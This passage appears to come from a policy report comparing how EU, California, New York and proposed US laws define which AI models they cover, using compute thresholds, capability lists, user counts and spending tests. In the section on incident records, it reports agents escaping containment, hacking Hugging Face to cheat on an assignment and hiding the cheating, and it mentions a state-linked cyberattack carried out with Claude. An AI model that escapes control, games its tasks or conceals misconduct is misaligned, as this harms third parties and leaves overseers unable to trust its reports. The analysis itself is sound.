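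California's law is broader than the EU's because it requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. A compute threshold suits these duties because the developer knows how much compute it used before anyone outside has seen the model. The gap in the EU's law arises because its duties depend on placing a model on the market, so changing the threshold would not close it.

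### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but think every better measure comes too late or costs too much to be a starting point. Testers can't examine a model's capabilities until it exists, but a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, because it has to plan and pay for the run. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

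Compute is also fairly hard to disguise. A developer might alter its score on a particular benchmark without making the model less capable, but if it uses less training compute with the same algorithms, the model will be weaker. A compute threshold also exempts small firms and universities, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost roughly $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

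They defend the threshold only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is reliable. Companies whose models exceed the threshold would notify the regulator, test those models and perhaps take a few precautions that they could later drop. The test results would then determine which lasting safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and warns against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

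Heim and Koessler would base most AI rules on something other than training compute. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems can arise with a model of any size. The EU's threshold misses a biased résumé scorer, but it doesn't need to cover one because other parts of the Act deal with hiring software.

Current laws largely follow this advice. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some testing and paperwork, and in the EU can ask the Commission to remove the classification. But the defence is weaker for dangerous models below the line, because they never get the closer look. Doctors who screen for a serious disease usually accept some false alarms so that they miss fewer cases. The same reasoning favours a low threshold, though France and Germany were pushing for a higher one.

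Heim and Koessler think it is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but evidence that the models above it pose little danger would be a reason to raise it. The claim about small firms will also weaken as computation gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $1 million by about 2030.

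The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, or 64-fold over three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, while better algorithms allow stronger models to stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the strong ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

### Designating models below the line

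The EU has a partial remedy, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives wide reach as one reason a model below the threshold might pose such a risk. The Commission has also said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power agents.

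Designation lets the Commission extend a rule to a harmful product that the rule's wording misses, a power officials usually lack. If DeepSeek-V3 or a small reasoning model proved as capable as the leading models, the Commission could designate it without waiting for legislators to change the compute threshold.

The Commission would have to know about the model first, though, and a company whose model is below the compute threshold has no duty to notify it. The Commission can ask the provider of a closed general-purpose model for its technical documentation, including test results. The Act exempts openly released models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, so the Commission might have to download those models and run its own tests. Designation is likely to work best for models that are already well known, and may miss a little-known model that is good at something dangerous.

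The definitions in California's and New York's laws include no equivalent power. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### An ageing proxy or a definition built on an archetype?

Unlike conditions such as a missing driver or an altered video, training compute was chosen because it rose with capability. In 2023 the most capable models also had the largest training runs, and GPT-4 was above 10²⁵ floating-point operations when EU negotiators settled on that threshold. Better algorithms have since weakened the connection, much as the Act's drafters anticipated when they required the Commission to update the number. To that extent, the threshold is an ordinary proxy that has become less accurate, and the Commission has been too slow to revise it.

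The EU's threshold also leaves out compute used for inference, because the technology that made it important came later. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. Researchers already knew from games that search during use could greatly improve a program, but few people outside the field expected this to matter so soon for chatbots.

California's legislators had less excuse for using the 2023 order's figure in SB 53. When they passed the bill in September 2025, reasoning models had been on sale for a year and DeepSeek-V3 had been out for nearly nine months. New York's legislators had a broader definition but dropped it when they brought their law into line with California's, so they appear to have left the gap deliberately.

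The two states also made the number a requirement, so a model below it is not covered. This is closer to the mistake in the earlier laws, because it excludes models that may be dangerous for reasons other than the size of the training run, which was the most visible feature of the frontier models of 2023. However, a company can tell in advance whether the law applies to it, which a New York employer using a résumé score cannot always do. The exclusion may also matter little as long as the companies with the largest training runs also make the most dangerous models.

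Legislators could lower the threshold. Rahman describes a proposed international ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, and a threshold at that level would cover DeepSeek-V3. It would also cover many models that nobody considers dangerous, and it would not single out a model whose danger comes from tools and inference compute added after training.

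## Capability lists and catastrophic-harm thresholds

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether the model could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group of participants used only the internet, while another also had the model with its safeguards removed. Plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk tolerable and that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk. The result was below both figures, but the company could not rule out that the model was dangerous, so it released the model with filters against weapons questions and tighter security against theft.

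A law can make this procedure mandatory by naming a dangerous capability, requiring a test for it, and setting a level at which the developer must add safeguards. The test measures danger more directly than a training-compute threshold does, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do.

### The EU's list and California's

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks. California's SB 53 has a similar list in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The full definition is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

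| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to build | Giving expert-level help to create or release a weapon |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
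| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not listed |
| Other crimes | Not listed separately | Acts with no meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them |
| Minimum harm | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

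Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies the tests. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result. The EU code similarly asks signatories to define their own measurable tiers of risk. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same weapons test, respond differently, and both comply.

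California's clause on cyberattacks uses the same autonomy test as the definitions of driverless cars and robot weapons. If a model explains to a terrorist how to make a nerve agent, the weapons clause applies, because helping is enough. But if a model finds a flaw in a power company's software and a criminal uses it to shut down the grid, the cyber clause arguably does not apply, because a person supervised the attack. The EU code covers both cases because it refers to "enabling" attacks.

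### Why separate deaths do not add up

SB 53 applies its numerical threshold to "a single incident". Suppose 60 people die by suicide over two years after long conversations with the same chatbot, and investigators blame the same fault in the model each time. The total exceeds 50, but each death followed a different conversation, so the largest single incident involves one death.

A lawyer for the families would have difficulty arguing that the release of the faulty model was the single incident, because the statute requires an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the things on its list, and the release is something the company did. The chatbot's conduct is also hard to fit into the list. It did not help to build a weapon or launch a cyberattack. Encouraging someone to commit suicide is a crime in California, but a separate one from murder, and SB 53 does not mention it. The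 model would also have to exceed the law's training-compute threshold.

The same problem arises with financial losses from fraud. If one AI agent with no human oversight tricked 600,000 people into paying $2,000 each, the loss would be $1.2 billion, and a court might treat the whole campaign as one incident. If 300 unrelated criminals used the same model to steal the same total, no single fraud would come close to $1 billion. Each fraud would also fall outside the definition because a human was overseeing it.

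Some of the law's reporting duties have a much lower threshold. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any loss of control or theft of model weights that results in even one death or injury. The EU goes further, since the AI Act counts a single death as a "serious incident" and the code of practice requires signatories to report a death within ten days if they know or have good reason to suspect that their model led to it. A developer could therefore have to report each of the 60 deaths to the EU but none of them to California.

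California's legislators apparently decided to deal with chatbot deaths separately from SB 53, since they passed SB 243, the companion chatbot law, in the same month. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they also acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

### What the records of harm leave out

No publicly known incident involving a frontier model appears to have reached California's threshold. The state's list omits wrongful welfare debts, crashes involving driver-assistance systems, sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots. The EU code is slightly better because it also calls for signatories to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, and gives public mental health as an example.

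The main public records of AI harm come from the news. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collect press reports, and Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024. The database includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after fairly simple flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings. Each crash killed far more than 50 people, but neither involved a frontier model. The database will miss most harm that is too small or too private to attract a reporter, such as software wrongly rejecting a job application.

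News coverage can also inflate the count. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards draws on press articles and has AI-generated summaries. One entry, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), records the announcement of a bill. The monitor labelled the story because it centred on warnings about advanced AI, although the article described no new harm. Counting such entries partly measures how much journalists write about a risk.

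Reports filed under the new laws should eventually help, but the public cannot read them yet. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and instead requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, starting in January 2027. Those summaries will cover only what the law defines as a critical safety incident.

A 2026 event shows how much that definition could exclude. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers that would help them complete their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Nobody was reported hurt, so the clause on loss of control would not apply, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The only clause that could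 require OpenAI to report the event covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute both conditions, even though the agents had broken into another company's systems.

AI companies publish their own accounts of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so even a catastrophic version of that campaign might have fallen outside SB 53's cyber clause. Such accounts include only what a company detects and decides to publish, and they contain little information about models that criminals download and run on their own computers.

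Studies of how people use chatbots are better at finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. Suppose one ChatGPT message in ten million asks for serious help with a weapon. A study of a million messages would have about a 90% chance of finding none, even though ChatGPT would receive 1,800 such requests a week at its 2025 volume of 18 billion weekly messages.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

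Capability lists can also cover far more systems than the example their drafters had in mind. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States, but it has not become law. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

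In an earlier, broader summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably meet that description. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, thought the proposal went too far. On the day of the announcement, he wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban.

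The bill raised the threshold for superintelligence but would also ban systems that show warning signs of it. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research, and gives hacking as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

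Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would outlaw models that leading companies already have. It notes that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as ones that "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". A press release is weak evidence of what a model can do, but there is better evidence for several of the traits.

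GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports Anthropic's figure that its systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The magazine *Reason* thinks this is enough to count as "automate" because that word, unlike "accelerate", is not qualified by "greatly". But a court could read "the process" as the whole of AI research, and 26% is well short of that.

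The phrase "greatly accelerate" may describe present systems better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. Without AI, then, the rate of improvement would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier rate, which means AI made progress at least a third faster.

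Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities advancing, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic already has. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. If Anthropic's policy counts a doubling as dramatic, a prosecutor could reasonably call it great.

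The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence of hacking, and the agents' attempts to hide their cheating are evidence of deception. The evidence on weapons is less clear. Anthropic's 2025 trial found that a model improved people's plans, but a better plan is far from a working weapon, and it is unclear how much help would count as "uplift". Whether current systems modify their own functions depends on what counts as a function. An agent that writes a new software tool and saves it for later has changed what it can do, though its trained parameters are the same.

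Reason's claim holds for the most advanced models, because a single trait is enough. Some of the wording could apply much more widely. The poker program Pluribus bluffed professional players in 2019, and a bluff is meant to deceive. Prosecutors would probably have to accept that a poker program could not lead to superintelligence, but the listed trait alone does not exclude such a program.

The sponsors might reply that the list works as intended, because they meant to cover today's leading models, which they regard as dangerous. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. But Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. A general-purpose model that helps a laboratory design drugs may also be able to break into computers, in which case the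 laboratory could not legally possess it.

### The case for acting before harm appears

The case for listing capabilities before anyone has misused them holds despite the bill's breadth, because past harm is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 50,000 people. The average toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without an attack (0.98¹⁰). Incident databases would then contain no such attacks, and a risk estimate based only on them would be zero. The record is even less useful when new models gain new capabilities, because it describes what older models did.

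This argument's weakness is that someone has to choose the 2%. The same calculation would justify almost any precaution if its supporters imagined a large enough disaster. Capability tests reduce the guesswork somewhat by showing whether models are getting better at the steps an attacker would need, but they cannot show whether an attacker will try or whether the attack would fail without the model's help.

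Cyberattacks are the best example so far of a listed danger that later became real. President Biden's 2023 order included "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" among the dangerous abilities in its definition of a dual-use model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

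Anthropic had an interest in presenting its model as unusually powerful, so an outside assessment matters. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. But it was unclear how much the model improved the practical work of finding flaws. The evidence therefore supported the part of the 2023 order's phrase about exploiting flaws much better than the part about finding them.

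That finding gives some support for a temporary restriction. A model that can turn known flaws into working attacks is most dangerous while many organisations have not fixed those flaws, so a few months of limited access could give defenders time to do so. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented, because there is no immediate release to compare it with.

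The restriction was also the company's own decision. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk assessments but does not forbid it to release a dangerous model. Much of the concern about Mythos was that it would help human hackers. The capability list anticipated events, but California's version fitted them badly because its cyber clause arguably leaves out such help.

Under the superintelligence bill's ban on hacking ability, Anthropic could not have shared Mythos with organisations defending their software, because those organisations would have possessed a system with a forbidden trait. In their summary, the sponsors propose that the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Limiting who can use a model, and for what, preserves more of its value than banning the skill.

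### Google's two regimes

Google wants to separate rules for dangerous capabilities from rules for everyday products. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Companies with frontier models would have to join. They would publish safety frameworks with tiers of risk and matching safeguards, undergo annual audits and, before releasing a materially new model, confirm that they had followed their frameworks.

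At first, the FARO could use the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models to cover. Google considers that threshold both too broad and too narrow, and wants a capability-based standard to replace it promptly. The new standard would cover models that can "meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks" or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would therefore include models that assist human hackers, which California's cyber clause does not. But it leaves out loss of control and manipulation, which are both on the EU's list.

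For widely used products such as chatbots, Google would rely mostly on existing law, with amendments for specific harms, and would not create a new regulator. It suggests that federal law ban gamified rewards, set a protocol for conversations about self-harm, and require chatbots to tell children that they are not sentient. Congress would also require watermarks on AI-generated content.

There are good reasons to regulate catastrophic risks somewhat separately from other harms. An expert on viruses may know little about suicide risk in teenagers, and an employer's résumé-scoring software does not need the security checks suited to a model that could attack a power grid. California already takes roughly this approach, with SB 53 covering catastrophic risks and SB 243 covering companion chatbots.

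Gregory Gondwe, a journalism scholar at the University of Alabama, objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026) that the division settles in advance which harms deserve special attention. He notes that cyberattacks and biological threats are dramatic and easy to imagine, while routine systems do harm gradually. He describes a workplace where software ranks applicants, assigns shifts, monitors staff and recommends dismissals. Each decision may seem minor, and several companies and managers share responsibility, so a worker may not be able to identify one act that broke the law. Existing law usually requires such an act, along with an injured person and someone to blame.

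His objection applies more strongly to Google's proposed division of the work than to dividing it at all. The FARO would look for danger before a release, with paid experts and regular audits. Under most existing law, officials hear about harm from everyday products when someone complains, and New York's experience with hiring software shows how few people complain about a system they don't know exists. Google also has a stake in how the work is divided. It sells both frontier models and everyday chatbots, and supported state bills that exempted chatbots built into other services.

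The two categories also overlap. Gemini is both a frontier model and a chatbot that teenagers talk to. Under Google's plan, auditors could eventually test before release whether Gemini helps with a cyberattack, but the FARO's standard would give them no reason to test how it answers a suicidal user. The proposed self-harm protocol would apply to those conversations, but the plan doesn't assign an outside body to check beforehand that the protocol works.

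Gondwe would change the FARO rather than reject it. He would give its board a majority of members who represent the public, make its funding compulsory and independently managed, and have summaries of its audits published. Google wants the final audit reports to go to the FARO confidentially, to protect security findings and trade secrets. Publishing full reports on how to break into a model would be risky, but the public could still learn from a summary which harms the auditors had looked for.

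## Ways to make definitions follow actual use

Legislators can bring a definition closer to the systems people use by testing the wording on real products before a vote, or by describing the harm instead of the technology. They can make coverage depend on how many people use a model or how large its developer is. They can also cover every system in an area and let companies argue for exemptions, or let an agency revise the definition after the law takes effect.

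### Testing a draft on real systems

*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that scores definitions of AI against seven conditions. Three concern the general approach. A definition should not name technologies that may become obsolete, favour one part of the market or use ambiguous technical terms. A fourth requires objective language, which rules out phrases such as "cognitive abilities".

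The other three conditions concern scope, and each has a list of examples. A definition should leave out methods from other fields, such as linear regression and thermostats. It should leave out ordinary computing, such as databases and compilers. It should include every AI technique, from evolutionary algorithms to language models.

A definition is rated "critical risk" if it covers anything on the two non-AI lists or favours part of the market, and "revision needed" if it fails in any other way.

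| Text | Covers non-AI methods? | Leaves out AI techniques? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2023 bill | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
| UK AI bill, 2023 | Yes | No | Critical risk |
| EU AI Act, 2021 draft | Yes | No | Critical risk (see below) |
| Brazil's bill 2338, 2023 | No | Yes | Revision needed |

Bezerra and colleagues call the EU draft a critical risk in their discussion, but their summary table seems to give it the milder score. The harsher score is right under their own rules, because the draft covered "statistical approaches".

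The scoring penalises a definition more for covering too much than for covering too little. Brazil's bill left out generative AI and still got the best score. The lists also sort methods by academic field, without regard to harm. Logistic regression is on a list of methods to exclude, although banks have long used it to decide who gets a loan. The UK's exam-grading algorithm also used old statistical methods, so a definition broad enough to cover it would risk a bad score.

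A legislature could still work from examples but take them from systems in use. Officials could gather these from procurement records, complaints and court cases, note which ones had harmed people, and check the draft against each. The sample would need to be fairly large. If one kind of software makes up 5% of harmful systems, a random sample of 40 of those systems has about a 13% chance of containing none of it (0.95⁴⁰). Complaints and court cases would also over-represent systems that people had already noticed, so officials would have to look for the others in procurement records.

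### Defining the harm

Schuett would drop the term "AI" from the scope of laws. Legislators would instead start with the risk they want to reduce and then name its main causes, which he sorts into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. One of his examples is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples).

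That rule is easy to apply, but it covers only systems that meet all its conditions. A police force could avoid it by buying face-recognition software that learned without labels. Schuett acknowledges that none of the three kinds of cause avoids under-inclusion on its own, and he recommends combining them, mainly to reduce over-inclusion. He suggests including the capability to make decisions "without human involvement", and accepts that this would exclude systems that only make suggestions. His proposal therefore removes a vague word but could keep the tests of technique and human role that leave out hiring software.

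Discrimination law does not rely on a description of technology. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and passing marks on two written tests. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the job. The same reasoning applies to a machine-learning résumé score and to a manager's handwritten formula.

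Employment discrimination law can also apply to a software vendor. Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley did not have to show that the software met a legal definition of AI.

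This approach creates uncertainty. An employer may not know that a test is unlawful until it has screened thousands of people, and experts can disagree about whether the test predicts performance. Applicants have a different problem because they rarely see anyone else's score. Enforcement can also change with the government. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects.

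Effects are an even poorer basis for laws on rare disasters. Heim and Koessler point out that the risk from general-purpose models is very hard to estimate, because there is little historical data on them and they can fail in a vast number of ways.

### Illinois's biometric law

A law can also define its scope by what a company collects from people. Illinois did this in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried about what would happen to their prints. The act requires private companies to publish a policy on keeping and destroying biometric data, and to get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of the retina, iris, hand or face.

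The example legislators had in mind was a fingerprint reader at a shop till. If they had copied its visible features, the law might have covered only payments, or only fingerprints. Instead, they listed several parts of the body and applied the law's duties regardless of the company's purpose.

Facebook later introduced software that recognised faces in users' photographs and suggested whom to tag. Users sued under the Illinois law in 2015. Facebook argued that the law excludes photographs, but the courts distinguished a photograph from a scan of facial geometry made from one, and the company settled for $650 million. The law also applied to Clearview AI, which had collected billions of pictures from the internet to build a face-search service. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

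The definition still has gaps. For example, it does not cover systems that recognise people by the way they walk, because gait is not on the list. Legislators also exempted public agencies, so the law does not restrict police use of face recognition.

Businesses complain mainly that the law covers too much. Many lawsuits concern employees who clock in with a finger or hand scan, usually knowingly. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023 it ruled that every scan was a separate violation, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent one and $5,000 for a reckless one. An employee who clocked in and out on 250 days could therefore claim at least $500,000. White Castle, the restaurant chain in that case, estimated it might owe more than $17 billion.

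Some companies kept products out of the state. Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognises faces. Supporters of the law could answer that a company can avoid all this liability by asking for consent.

In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company. That removed the most extreme sums without changing the list of biometric identifiers, so the penalty caused much of the problem. A legislature that wants a broad definition may need to set lower penalties for harmless breaches from the start.

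### Counting users

The EU AI Act takes some account of how widely people use a model. When the Commission considers designating a model as posing systemic risk, Annex XIII requires it to consider the model's size, data, training compute, types of input and output, capabilities, reach and number of registered end users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That is about 0.03% of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses.

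Passing 10,000 does not automatically bring a model under the stricter rules. The Commission must assess the criteria as a whole, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. Lawyers disagree about whether reach alone could be enough. The same recital refers to high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact due to reach, which suggests it could. But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats high-impact capabilities as essential, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to them. Courts seem more likely to accept this narrower reading, since it rests on an article of the Act and recitals cannot override articles.

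Counting users also misses specialised models. Training ESM3, a model of proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, citing its specific type of input and output. Biologists are a small market, so regulators who looked at user numbers would probably never notice such a model.

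Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, worked out for the Commission's research service how authorities could count a model's users. Each company that offers a model would report how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests that month, and the authorities would add up the reports for each model.

Counting a model's users is difficult because many people use it through someone else's product. If a travel app with two million users sends all their questions to a model through one account, the company that hosts the model sees one user, so the app's operator would have to report its users too. People who use the same model through several products would then be counted more than once.

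Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of companies would have to report, and they suggest treating reach as a serious factor only when a model has millions of users. They reject downloads and online mentions as substitutes because these do not measure use and some are easy to inflate. Surveys would not work either, since few people know which version of a model they are using.

Because the proposal counts each model's users separately, a developer with 12 million users could keep its counts low by spreading those users across four slightly different versions and reporting three million for each. Regulators would need a rule for combining the user counts of similar versions.

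The EU has already had a dispute like this under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million counted, because the rest had not been exposed to products from outside sellers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the argument because Zalando could not show which users had seen those products.

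For many of the systems that harm people, a bigger problem is who counts as a user. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, not those who receive an automated decision, because otherwise almost everyone online would count. If 50 recruiters use a model to score a million applicants, it has 50 users. A law on hiring or benefits could count the people scored instead, a number that employers and public agencies can get from their own records.

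The same researchers concede that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They mainly worry about biases that slightly shift what millions of people believe, which they think is almost certainly happening now. A regulator that counted users would therefore be looking for different harms than one that used training-compute thresholds.

### Regulating the company

A threshold applied to each model can miss a dangerous small model from a large developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer instead. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

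For a small reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1-mini, it would not matter how much training compute the company had used or whether the model counted as new. The law could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as a spy among the staff or the theft of a training method.

Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that only a handful of firms would be involved. California's SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue in its revenue test, according to the National Law Review.

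Developers can also use accounting to avoid a law. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that they could leave out much of their work if the rules let them ignore repeated computations and abandoned branches of development. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion, including $300 million on failed attempts. If the failed attempts don't count, it reports $900 million and falls below the law's spending threshold.

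A spending test also covers some start-ups that a revenue test leaves out, as New York's switch from one to the other showed. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that a model's cost is a bad way to tell small developers from large ones. a16z invests in AI start-ups, so it benefits if the law leaves them out.

Others would rather keep the focus on models. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argued that the special risks of advanced models come from the models themselves, and that the developers of those models vary widely. They preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures, including tests of capability.

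Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could cover too little. If models well behind the leaders became able to help build biological weapons, a law covering only the biggest spenders would not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They also set aside narrow software, such as systems that process insurance claims.

Even the sample text has some features of an archetype, since it refers to deep neural networks "or comparable" designs and to reasoning that matches or surpasses "typical human cognition". A company could dispute whether its research aimed to build such a system, though it would have a weak case if it had told investors it was building one.

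### Covering systems by default

Under New York City's hiring law, an employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, and nobody else sees its reasoning. A legislature could instead cover all software used for a purpose such as hiring and require any company that wants an exemption to file its reasons.

The EU AI Act has a partial version in its exemption for low-risk systems whose purpose is on the high-risk list. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that claims the exemption must write down its risk assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties, so there is little evidence of how providers will use the exemption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement to save paperwork. Providers would then keep the assessment in their own files until a regulator asked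 for it.

The filing also helps only with systems that meet the outer definition of AI. A hand-written benefits formula that does not count as AI needs no exemption, so its owner does not have to file.

Arnold and Bernardo list the choices legislators face in designing an exemption. Legislators could require a company to supply evidence that it qualifies, or let it simply declare that it does. They could require an outside auditor or a regulator to agree. They could also make the exemption expire, or make it depend on what happens in the first months of use. A self-declared, permanent exemption would be cheap but would resemble New York's arrangement, except that the public could see who had claimed it.

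The burden can be heavy if the purpose is too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a firm might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses that used AI, but a mid-sized company with no specialist staff would have had to work out whether the bill covered each of its tools.

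Officials also have to read what companies file. If 20,000 companies claimed an exemption and each claim took half a day to check, checking them all would take about 45 people a full year. One person could check a random 2% in a year. Random checks with real penalties for false claims would probably be enough, and they would reach employers that nobody had complained about.

### Incident reports and registers

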